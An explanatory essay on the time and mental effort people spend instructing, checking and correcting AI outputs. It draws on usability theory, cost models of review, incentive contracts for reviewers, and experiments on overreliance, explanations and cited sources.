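# The effort of understanding, using and checking AI systems

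## The kinds of effort that using an AI system takes

AI systems draft letters, read medical scans, write software and carry out long office tasks with little help, but a person usually still has to ask for the right thing, understand the output, check it and fix what is wrong. The interaction cost of a system is the time and mental effort all of this takes. The checking cost is the part spent finding out whether an output or action is right. Employers and lawmakers often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, and whether anyone does depends heavily on how much effort it takes.

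### What the effort consists of

Suppose a tenant writes to a firm that manages rented flats, complaining that the heating failed for nine days in January and asking for money back. An office worker at the firm could write the reply alone in half an hour, but asks an AI system for a draft.

A worker who uses an AI system to write to a tenant first has to state the task: who the tenant is, what happened, what the firm will pay and what tone to take. The worker then waits, for seconds if the system is drafting a letter and perhaps for hours if it is an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. Checking the draft takes more effort than reading it. The worker can read in two seconds that the firm will credit the tenant £80, but finding out that £80 is wrong means opening the repair log, counting nine days without heat and multiplying by the £10 a day that the firm pays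 in such cases. Correcting the letter may mean changing one figure or asking for a new draft. If the system can also send the letter and post the credit, intervening becomes a separate job, in which the worker has to stop an action before it happens or undo it afterwards.

### Norman's two gulfs

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) gives the usual account of where this effort comes from. It describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants from the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation separates what the machine displays from the person's understanding of whether the goal has been met. Norman, a cognitive scientist, divided the interaction into seven stages: establishing a goal, forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions, executing it, perceiving the machine's new state, interpreting that state, and evaluating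 it against the goal.

In Norman's worked example, someone prints a draft of a letter from a word processor of the time and thinks it looks wrong. The machine can't act on "improve the appearance of the letter", so the writer narrows the goal to changing indented paragraphs into block paragraphs, and then to replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file. To see whether the change worked, the writer has to form another intention, to format and print the file again. Delay makes checking harder because people forget exactly what they did and why. Norman had a refrigerator whose temperature took 24 hours to settle after a change of setting, and he found it almost impossible to learn what the controls did.

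*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) argues that the wider the gulfs are, the more thinking a person has to do to bridge them. In one of its examples, an operator wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the current level. The operator can get the rate from the gauge, but only by watching it for a while and working the rate out mentally.

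A system that takes requests in ordinary language will accept "make this letter look better" as it stands. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that large language models narrow the gulf of execution for this reason, but may widen the gulf of evaluation because their output is probabilistic. It adds that users can also have difficulty forming an intention in the first place, a step that older design work mostly took for granted. A user may not know whether the system can do the task, how to put the request, or what a good answer would look like. In the paper's example, a user types only "Write a toast for Taylor" but wants a warm five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and a mention of golf.

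If forming the request counts as part of execution, open-ended text widens the gulf of execution. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that earlier systems worked with a limited set of intentions: a library of plans, a demonstrated procedure or a fixed model of possible actions. The limit also helped users. A form with a box for the number of days without heating makes the worker supply the number, whereas an empty text box accepts the request without it, and the draft may still look complete. Norman had already suspected that it might be "undoable" to give people a clear picture of how a general-purpose system works when its range of users and uses is nearly unlimited.

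On the evaluation side, the letter resembles the water gauge. Hundreds of different letters would do, so the worker has no single right answer to compare the draft with, and the sentence about the £80 reads as smoothly as a correct one would. Chat adds to the effort. Hutchins and colleagues noted that in a conversation people can refer to what someone said earlier but cannot operate on it. A worker who asks in a chat window for a softer second paragraph may get a whole new letter, and then has to reread the parts that were already fine. Editing the draft in place avoids this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists more hands-on interfaces like this among the remedies, along with models that understand their users better.

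Agents can add to the effort of using and checking AI systems, because a finished result hides the steps that produced it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of this problem. In the first, eight people used a spreadsheet agent that paused after each step. Three had trouble turning their goals into instructions, and five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how the correction would affect later ones. The researchers then built Pista, an agent that shows the formula behind each step and lets users branch off and go back, and compared it with an ordinary agent in a study of 16 people. Users caught errors that, in the researchers' judgment, they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. The paper concludes that real oversight requires taking part in the work while it happens, though 16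 people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Taking part also has drawbacks, since people in the first study found that steps that were too small felt wordy and interrupted the work.

### Usability

Usability depends on more than low effort. The ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines it as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach those goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, including time and human effort, in relation to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings.

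Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use, so the same product can be usable in one office and not in the next. A worker who handled the heating complaint will spot the wrong sum at once, while a temporary replacement has to look everything up. A product can also do well on some elements of the definition and badly on others. For example, a worker may finish quickly and be thoroughly pleased with a letter that promises the wrong amount.

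### When the system saves time

Using the system saves time when

instructing + checking + (chance of an error × repair time) < doing the task alone.

Time spent waiting for the system also counts toward the total if the worker can do nothing else meanwhile, though for a letter it is close to zero. Suppose the worker takes 4 minutes to instruct the system and 8 to read and check the draft, and one draft in five needs a 25-minute repair. Repairs then add 5 minutes per draft on average, so the total is 17 minutes, compared with 30 for writing the letter without the system. If checking takes 20 minutes, the total is 29 and the system saves only one minute.

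| Case | Instruct | Check | Average repair | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check, 20% of drafts wrong | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Slow check, 20% wrong | 4 | 20 | 5 | 29 | 1 |
| Slow check, no drafts wrong | 4 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Quick check, 50% wrong | 4 | 8 | 12.5 | 24.5 | 5.5 |

The last two rows come out nearly equal. A faultless system that takes 20 minutes to check saves this worker about as much as a system that is wrong half the time and takes 8. (A worker who knew that the system was faultless would skip the check, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere.)

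*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real professional tasks, uses the same sum: the model's working time, plus an expert's reviewing time, plus the time a human needs to redo what fails. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) worked through its figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025. An expert took 404 minutes over a task, a review took 109 and the model took under 5. Graders preferred the model's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo all the remaining drafts from scratch, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. If no draft needs fixing, it is about 3.6 times as fast, and a model that answered instantly would raise that only to 3.7. Models have improved since then, but they can't exceed this limit unless reviews get shorter. The figures have two weaknesses. Lijo uses the time experts spent grading as a stand-in for the time a real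 review takes, and *GDPval* leaves out the time people commonly spend reviewing a human's work. If a manager would read the tenant's letter whoever wrote it, that reading time should be counted for both the human and the model.

Reported time savings at work are modest. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), working time fell by an average of 3.8% among workers who had used generative AI in the week before the survey. It hardly changed for about half of them, and a small group reported working longer, which the study tentatively attributes to learning, prompting and coordination.

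The simple sum also assumes that a check finds every error. Suppose the worker's 8-minute check catches only half of them. Repairs now average 2.5 minutes and the total falls from 17 minutes to 14.5, but one letter in ten goes out with an error. Lijo makes the same point with two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6, leaving someone else to deal with the wrong figures later. Lijo's remedy is to report the break-even point, at which the harm from errors cancels out the time saved. The worker who misses half the errors saves 15.5 minutes a letter and lets through an extra 0.1 errors a letter (assuming none when writing alone), so the system saves time overall only if a wrong letter takes the firm less than 155 minutes to put right.

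### Who checks, and for whom

The people involved in the letter need separate names because the person who saves time is often not the one harmed by an error. The user is the worker who asks for the draft. The reviewer is whoever the firm expects to check it, which may be the same worker or a manager who signs the letter. The tenant is the person affected, who never sees the system. An auditor later checks a sample of letters and records to find out how often the drafts were wrong and how often reviewers missed the errors. ISO uses "user" more broadly, for anyone who makes use of a system's output, which could include the manager and even the tenant.

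Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and have the ability and authority to correct, override or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation must deliberately assign this job and train people for it. They treat user and overseer as roles, so one person can hold both. They also distinguish overseeing single outputs as they appear from overseeing the system's record over weeks, and from enforcing rules and contracts. The worker who corrects £80 to £90 is overseeing a single output. Someone who notices in March that the system keeps miscounting days in its drafts, and changes the instructions for everyone, is overseeing the record.

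Overreliance is accepting a wrong output. Automation bias is a tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems that the automation did not flag. If the drafting tool highlights two doubtful dates and the worker checks only those, the worker misses the wrong sum because of automation bias. A worker who knows the drafts are unreliable but sends one anyway because the workday is almost over is also overrelying, but not mainly because of automation bias. An explanation is information given with an output to show how or why the system produced it, such as a line under the draft reading "8 days × £10". The worker can easily find the mistake from this line if they remember that there were nine days or look up the number.

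### What effective oversight needs

Oversight takes more than naming a reviewer. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs skill, authority, willingness and a correct picture of the situation, as well as a workable action at a cost the organisation will bear. The organisation also has to provide time. At 8 minutes a letter, checking sixty letters takes eight hours, before the reviewer has corrected any of them. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates only an illusion of control when people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm.

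*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list, by Sterz and colleagues, of what an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. The paper's workshops concern the last of these. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops suggest that motivation depends on how the work is arranged as well as on the person, but there were only four, all small, and they cannot show which approach catches more errors.

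### Bainbridge's irony

The difficulty is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of process plants and aircraft flight decks automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator as "an arbitrary collection of tasks". With the easy parts of the work automated, the operator typically has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over can be harder than the old job, because something has already gone wrong and operators who no longer run the process are out of practice.

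Watching an automated system is no easier, because people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking the operator to judge whether the computer does the job well, when the plant installed it because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. And if human judgment was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Computer help can even add to the operator's work. In an experiment by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with computer aid because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the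 computer.

This argument applies only partly to the tenant's letter. The system writes the polite paragraphs, which are the easy part, and the worker still has the hard part of deciding what the firm owes and whether an apology admits fault. But the letter is not urgent, and the worker may know things about the case that the system does not, so checking the draft is feasible. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly as systems work faster than people can read, or do better than the people who review them. Bainbridge concluded that where a person must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even when that is not the most efficient way to run it. Pista, the spreadsheet agent, loses speed in this way because it stops after each step.

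## How people decide whether to check an AI's output

A worker who is able to check a draft, and has the time, may still send it unread. The simplest account of this treats checking as a matter of costs and benefits. A person checks when

c < d · p · L

where c is the checking cost, p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, and L is the loss the person avoids by finding it in time.

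Suppose an AI's output has a 5% chance of containing an error, a check finds 70% of errors, and a missed error takes the person an hour of rework. A check then saves at most 0.7 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.1 minutes of rework on average. If the chance of an error falls to 1%, it saves at most 25 seconds. The check takes as long as before and finds the same share of errors, but it is much less likely to find one.

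This is why people check less when AI improves, which can let more errors through. Suppose a check takes one minute. When 5% of outputs have errors, the check is worth doing, and 1.5% of outputs still have errors afterwards. If the error rate falls to 2%, a check would save only 50 seconds of rework on average, so the person stops checking and all of the 2% get through. The person still gains, because the average time spent on checks and rework falls from 1.9 minutes per output to 1.2, but other people affected by the errors are worse off.

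The condition includes only the loss that the person checking would bear. In the tenant letter example, one draft in five was wrong, and an 8-minute check might catch half of the errors. If a wrong letter takes up two hours of the firm's time, checking would save the firm an average of 12 minutes per letter. But if a colleague handles complaints and the worker loses only five minutes over each wrong letter, checking would save the worker an average of half a minute. The worker then has good reason to skip a check that the firm wants, even without being lazy or trusting the system too much. The tenant's loss affects the decision only if the worker cares about it or has to answer for it.

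People's accounts of when they check roughly match the condition. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reported checking more when a wrong answer would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when it seemed illogical. Another checked only answers that seemed strange, on "gut instinct". An error like the wrong sum in the tenant's letter doesn't seem strange, so p seems low even though a check is needed. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check, though people did not check consistently. Both sources rely on self-reports.

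How a system presents its uncertainty also affects checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw the AI's uncertainty about its answer as a whole had about twice the odds of reporting that they used the source links as participants who saw it for each relation stated in the answer. One participant in the second group did not verify the answer because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes such misjudgments in an economic model, in which workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability partly determine whether a better AI improves joint results.

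### Five experiments with mazes

By the early 2020s, experiments had repeatedly found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use them. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants.

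Participants said which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. In some conditions it also showed its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would have been 25% with random guessing. The differences here are coefficients from statistical models, not percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

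The first experiment (340 people) used easy (10×10), medium (25×25) and hard (50×50) mazes. Among people who saw only the AI's suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones, by 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48). Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference in easy mazes (0.16) or in medium ones (0.92, with an interval that includes zero), although the researchers had predicted a reduction in medium mazes. In hard mazes, highlighting reduced overreliance by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76). Following a highlighted route to see if it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving a 50×50 maze.

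In the second experiment, the researchers made the explanation harder to use by giving 170 new people the route in words ("left, up, right..."). They compared this group with the 170 people who had seen the route highlighted. Overreliance was 1.63 higher with the written route in both medium and hard mazes. Written directions worked no better than no explanation, though they contained the same information as the highlighted route.

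The third experiment instead made errors obvious. It was exploratory and added only 31 people, all of whom had hard mazes. For 16 of them, the line stopped where it met a wall, which reduced overreliance by 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) compared with a bare suggestion. For the other 15, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. This shows that people reject an answer they know is wrong. However, a colour change that marks every error is closer to an alarm than to an explanation, and a real system that could mark all its own errors would hardly need a reviewer.

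In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The higher rate reduced overreliance by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting the route reduced it by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), so making the check easier had a larger effect than raising pay fiftyfold.

The fifth experiment (76 people) used a method called cognitive effort discounting to measure how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for 50. If they took the explanation, the next offer for it was 25 credits, and if they refused, it was 75. After five such choices, the offer approached the amount at which the person had no preference between the two options. Someone whose offer settled at 70 was giving up 30 credits for the explanation. People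 gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 18.6 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. Since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes, the highlighted route was worth about 1.9 cents more per maze than the written one. The sums are tiny, but people gave up more pay for the kinds of help that had reduced overreliance in the earlier experiments.

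These findings come from a short, low-stakes game that some participants enjoyed, with explanations that always revealed the AI's errors. In pilots, small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar, altered the results. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80%, so the experiments tested the effects of the effort of checking and the reward for being right, but not the effect of the AI's accuracy.

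### Effort when the AI is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the chance of error varied from case to case. The experiment, run in July 2024, had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement they saw an estimate by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of $20.

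Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement, and searched less, when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. The condition predicts a fall, because a check can find almost nothing when p is close to zero, but it doesn't predict that people would still spend 60% as long on statements the AI was sure about, even allowing for reading time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had adopted the AI's answer. At 50%, they got 62% of answers right, which was better than the AI.

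Agarwal and colleagues trace the lost accuracy mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. When participants called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1.

They recommend letting the AI decide alone when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and giving people the remaining cases together with the estimate. In September 2024 they tested this policy against four alternatives with new participants.

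| Who decides | What people see of the AI's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, in every case | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People, in every case | The full estimate | 72.3% |
| People, in every case | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Only the average for their cases | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The full estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The last two rows do not differ significantly, so nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same case.

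The researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, without testing new people. They assumed that people respond to a given estimate as they did in 2024. With web search, Sol alone gets 86.4% of cases right. The recommended policy would pass 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people saw Sol's estimate and decided every case themselves, accuracy would drop to 83.0%.

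The recommendation depends on calibrated estimates, and the version tested treats all errors as equally bad. That is reasonable for trivia from Wikipedia, but in a bail decision or a diagnosis, the few errors a confident AI makes may be the most harmful, and under this policy nobody checks them. For fields where society may want people to make the final decision, Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing them the full estimate, though reducing it to three levels works about as well.

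### The rising price of vigilance

If an AI's errors are rare and nobody can predict where they will occur, an employer who wants them caught has to get people to check all of its output. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, warns that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. The argument comes from a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the school, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate the argument and prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

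The employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works, and so pays for correct results. A reviewer who approves everything unread still submits a correct result with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability by d · p. With a reward of R for each correct result, the reviewer gains from checking only if d · p · R is greater than c, which is the checking condition with the reward in place of the loss. Suppose a check takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents and finds 70% of errors. The reward then has to exceed $14 per result when 5% of outputs are wrong, $71 when 1% are wrong and $714 when 0.1% are wrong. The employer pays this reward on almost every output, because almost all outputs are correct before the reviewer sees them.

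Yin and colleagues show that when pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/p as p approaches zero. Paying only for a random sample of results doesn't avoid this. Other payment formulas might slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as long as it depends only on accuracy.

The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero. An employer who could fine reviewers for missed errors would avoid the problem, since the fine would have to be large but reviewers would rarely pay it. Few people would accept a possible $714 fine on a task worth 50 cents, though dismissal or the loss of a professional licence can work similarly. The model also leaves out pride in the work. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative doubts that professional norms alone can sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

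According to the Wharton summary, firms in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The last option has a precedent in work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, they argued that giving an AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation. Drivers, for example, may stop checking their mirrors. The fact-checking experiment found this effect, but it was too weak to justify hiding the AI's estimates.

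Wharton advises rewarding oversight explicitly and preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The checking condition shows why predictable weakness helps. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a check on any output is worth 25 seconds. Suppose the system can mark 5% of its outputs as doubtful, and 15% of those are wrong. With the same d and L as before, a check is then worth more than 6 minutes on a doubtful output and about 7 seconds on any other. Reviewers who check only the doubtful outputs see three quarters of all the errors.

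Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for catching errors the employer has planted. The employer decides how many to plant, so the reviewer's reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of just over $14 per catch is enough to motivate checking however good the AI becomes, and it costs the employer about 50 cents per task on average. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

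### Choice or bias

Many psychologists think people overrely on AI because they accept its suggestions quickly and automatically, without weighing up whether to check them. They think the suggestion then anchors any further thought, and that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust.

If overreliance is a choice, it should fall when checking takes less effort or being right brings a greater reward, and people should put more effort into checking when an error is more likely. If it comes from habit and bias, much of it should remain even when checking is easy and well rewarded, and people should feel sure of the wrong answers they have accepted. Both views predict that people check less as AI improves, because a long run of correct answers lowers the expected chance of error and also builds a habit of not checking. A decline in checking over time therefore can't show which view is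 right.

The maze and fact-checking experiments both fit the choice view well. In the fact-checking experiment, the same people worked harder on some statements than on others depending on the estimate they saw, which a fixed habit would not produce. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who had a language model's explanation to help them check relied more on the AI's answer when it was a list or a summary, which is harder to check. The paper suggests they may have been avoiding effort.

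*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance largely to incentives that give people no reason to think. The bonuses it tested, some of which depended on the AI's confidence, improved the combined results of people and AI, but they also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks that people completed. The confidence-based bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI even where it was clearly better, so bonuses can make people more suspicious without making them better at judging which answers to doubt.

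In other experiments, a bonus and feedback reduced overreliance on AI but did not remove it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. People who could consult an AI assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The increase supports the choice view, but the 58% of faulty advice that people still accepted, and their confidence, fit bias better.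 Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to money.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped answering "I don't know" when AI advice was available. Paying them for accuracy made them ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" less often than without AI.

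Defenders of the choice view can reply that 20 cents was too little for the effort. That may be true, but they need to measure separately how burdensome people find the effort, as the fifth maze experiment did. Otherwise they could explain any result by assuming whatever burden fits it. The fact-checking experiment is a problem for the bias view, because people there followed the AI too little. Their overconfidence was a bias, but it had the opposite effect to automation bias. The two views also overlap in practice, because interfaces that force people to think before they accept an answer can reduce overreliance either by breaking a habit or by making blind acceptance take more effort.

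*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that people simply choose whether to check. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other heard that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50 if they met a stricter standard of accuracy. With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group, as the choice view predicts, but accepted more of the wrong advice. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct judgment when the AI disagreed, but only in the low-stakes group.

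The study is small, and the difference in stakes may have been weaker than intended, because both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, the highest possible. Johnson suggests that the pictures were hard to judge and that people under pressure deferred to the AI because they could not confirm their own view. In terms of the checking condition, d was low, and more time or a larger reward does little to help a person who has no good way to find the error. The AI in this experiment gave only a diagnosis, without anything like the highlighted route that let people in the maze experiments see where the AI went through a wall.

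## When explanations make checking easier

A highlighted route helped people with hard mazes because they could see at a glance whether it went through a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

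Fok and Weld's goal is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. They list 29 experimental tasks from published work. In 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Only three of those 24 showed complementary performance, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce it without an explanation. In the other five tasks, people could verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. This supports the rule that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but it doesn't really test the rule, because Fok and Weld already knew the results of the experiments they were sorting.

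When checking is as easy as following a marked route, even a poor AI can help. In Fok and Weld's example, Avery sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations show for certain when it is right. Avery accepts those answers and gets 80% of the remaining images right alone, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. (The sum leaves out the time Avery spends checking the AI's wrong answers.)

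A list of the features that most influenced an AI's recommendation does not let a person check whether the recommendation is right. Suppose a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan and gives low income, existing debts and a short time in the job as its main reasons. The loan officer learns what influenced the recommendation, but not whether the applicant would repay.

Whether an explanation makes an answer easier to check depends as much on the task as on the form of the explanation. If someone asks where Einstein was born, an AI can highlight the sentence in a reliable biography that names Ulm, and the person can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if the question is whether a film review is favourable, the AI might wrongly say yes and highlight praise for the special effects, when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to check the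 answer, so the highlighting saves them no work.

Highlighting the parts of an image that an AI relied on sometimes exposes a bad answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt it. But wrong answers often come with credible reasons, and a bad reason doesn't prove the answer wrong, so the doctor still has to read the scan from scratch.

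### Why many answers have no cheap check

A small change to the question can remove the easy way to check the answer. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, the person can reject that route but still doesn't know whether the maze has a way out. A route to one exit is also little help in checking which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that routes to all three would help, although the person would still have to trust that each was the shortest route to its exit. Claims that something is missing are also hard to check. If a draft letter to a tenant says that the repair log contains no earlier complaint, the worker has to read the log to check it.

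Other questions depend on facts that do not exist yet. Two loan applicants can have identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. The loan officer could not predict which one will repay from any explanation drawn from the files. Some questions, such as whether an apology has the right tone, have no demonstrably correct answer.

The reader also needs enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer. Fok and Weld take this condition from research on groups, where a member who has solved a problem can convince the others only if they know enough to follow the solution. Someone who can't read the equations will find a full physics derivation no easier to check than a bare answer.

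### Other uses of explanations

Fok and Weld acknowledge that people want explanations for more than deciding whether to accept an answer, and they limit their rule to decisions about single cases. For example, an engineer who notices that a model keeps highlighting the hospital's stamp on scans has found a fault in the model, whether or not any particular diagnosis was wrong. Doctors might also learn a new warning sign from the explanations given by a model that outperforms them.

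Explanations also help people contest decisions, which is one reason some laws grant a right to them. An applicant refused a loan may see "low income" on the list of reasons and discover that the bank recorded half their salary. The loan officer could not have spotted the error from the list, but the applicant knows the right figure.

Unlike verification, these uses need faithful explanations. A marked route through a maze is just as useful for checking the answer if the AI found the exit another way. But an engineer looking for faults learns nothing from reasons that played no part in the model's answer.

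### Making people think first

Some designers try to make people think before they accept an answer, as checklists and deliberate pauses do in medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75% of the meals and failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the rest.

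One design showed the AI's advice only if the participant clicked a button. In another, participants gave their own answer first and could then change it. The third made participants wait 30 seconds for the advice. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with cognitive forcing, compared with 49% among people who had no AI.

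Over all the meals, people got both choices right 35% of the time with the ordinary designs and 33% with cognitive forcing, which is not a significant difference. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with cognitive forcing, at about 41% compared with 46%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss was enough to cancel the gain when it was wrong. Someone who copied the AI every time would have got both choices right 75% of the time.

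Fok and Weld would say this makes "overreliance" a doubtful measure. In their view, it is appropriate for people to follow an AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, even if it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, people in the meal experiment relied on the AI too little.

Participants also found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's scores hardly changed. Cognitive forcing makes a check harder to skip without making it easier to do, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption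 can increase mental load and reduce performance.

### Sources and citations

A link to a source gives the reader something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each saw eight hard factual questions with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, but also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding sources instead raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%.

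People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. As with the maze route, readers could find the error without looking anywhere else. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

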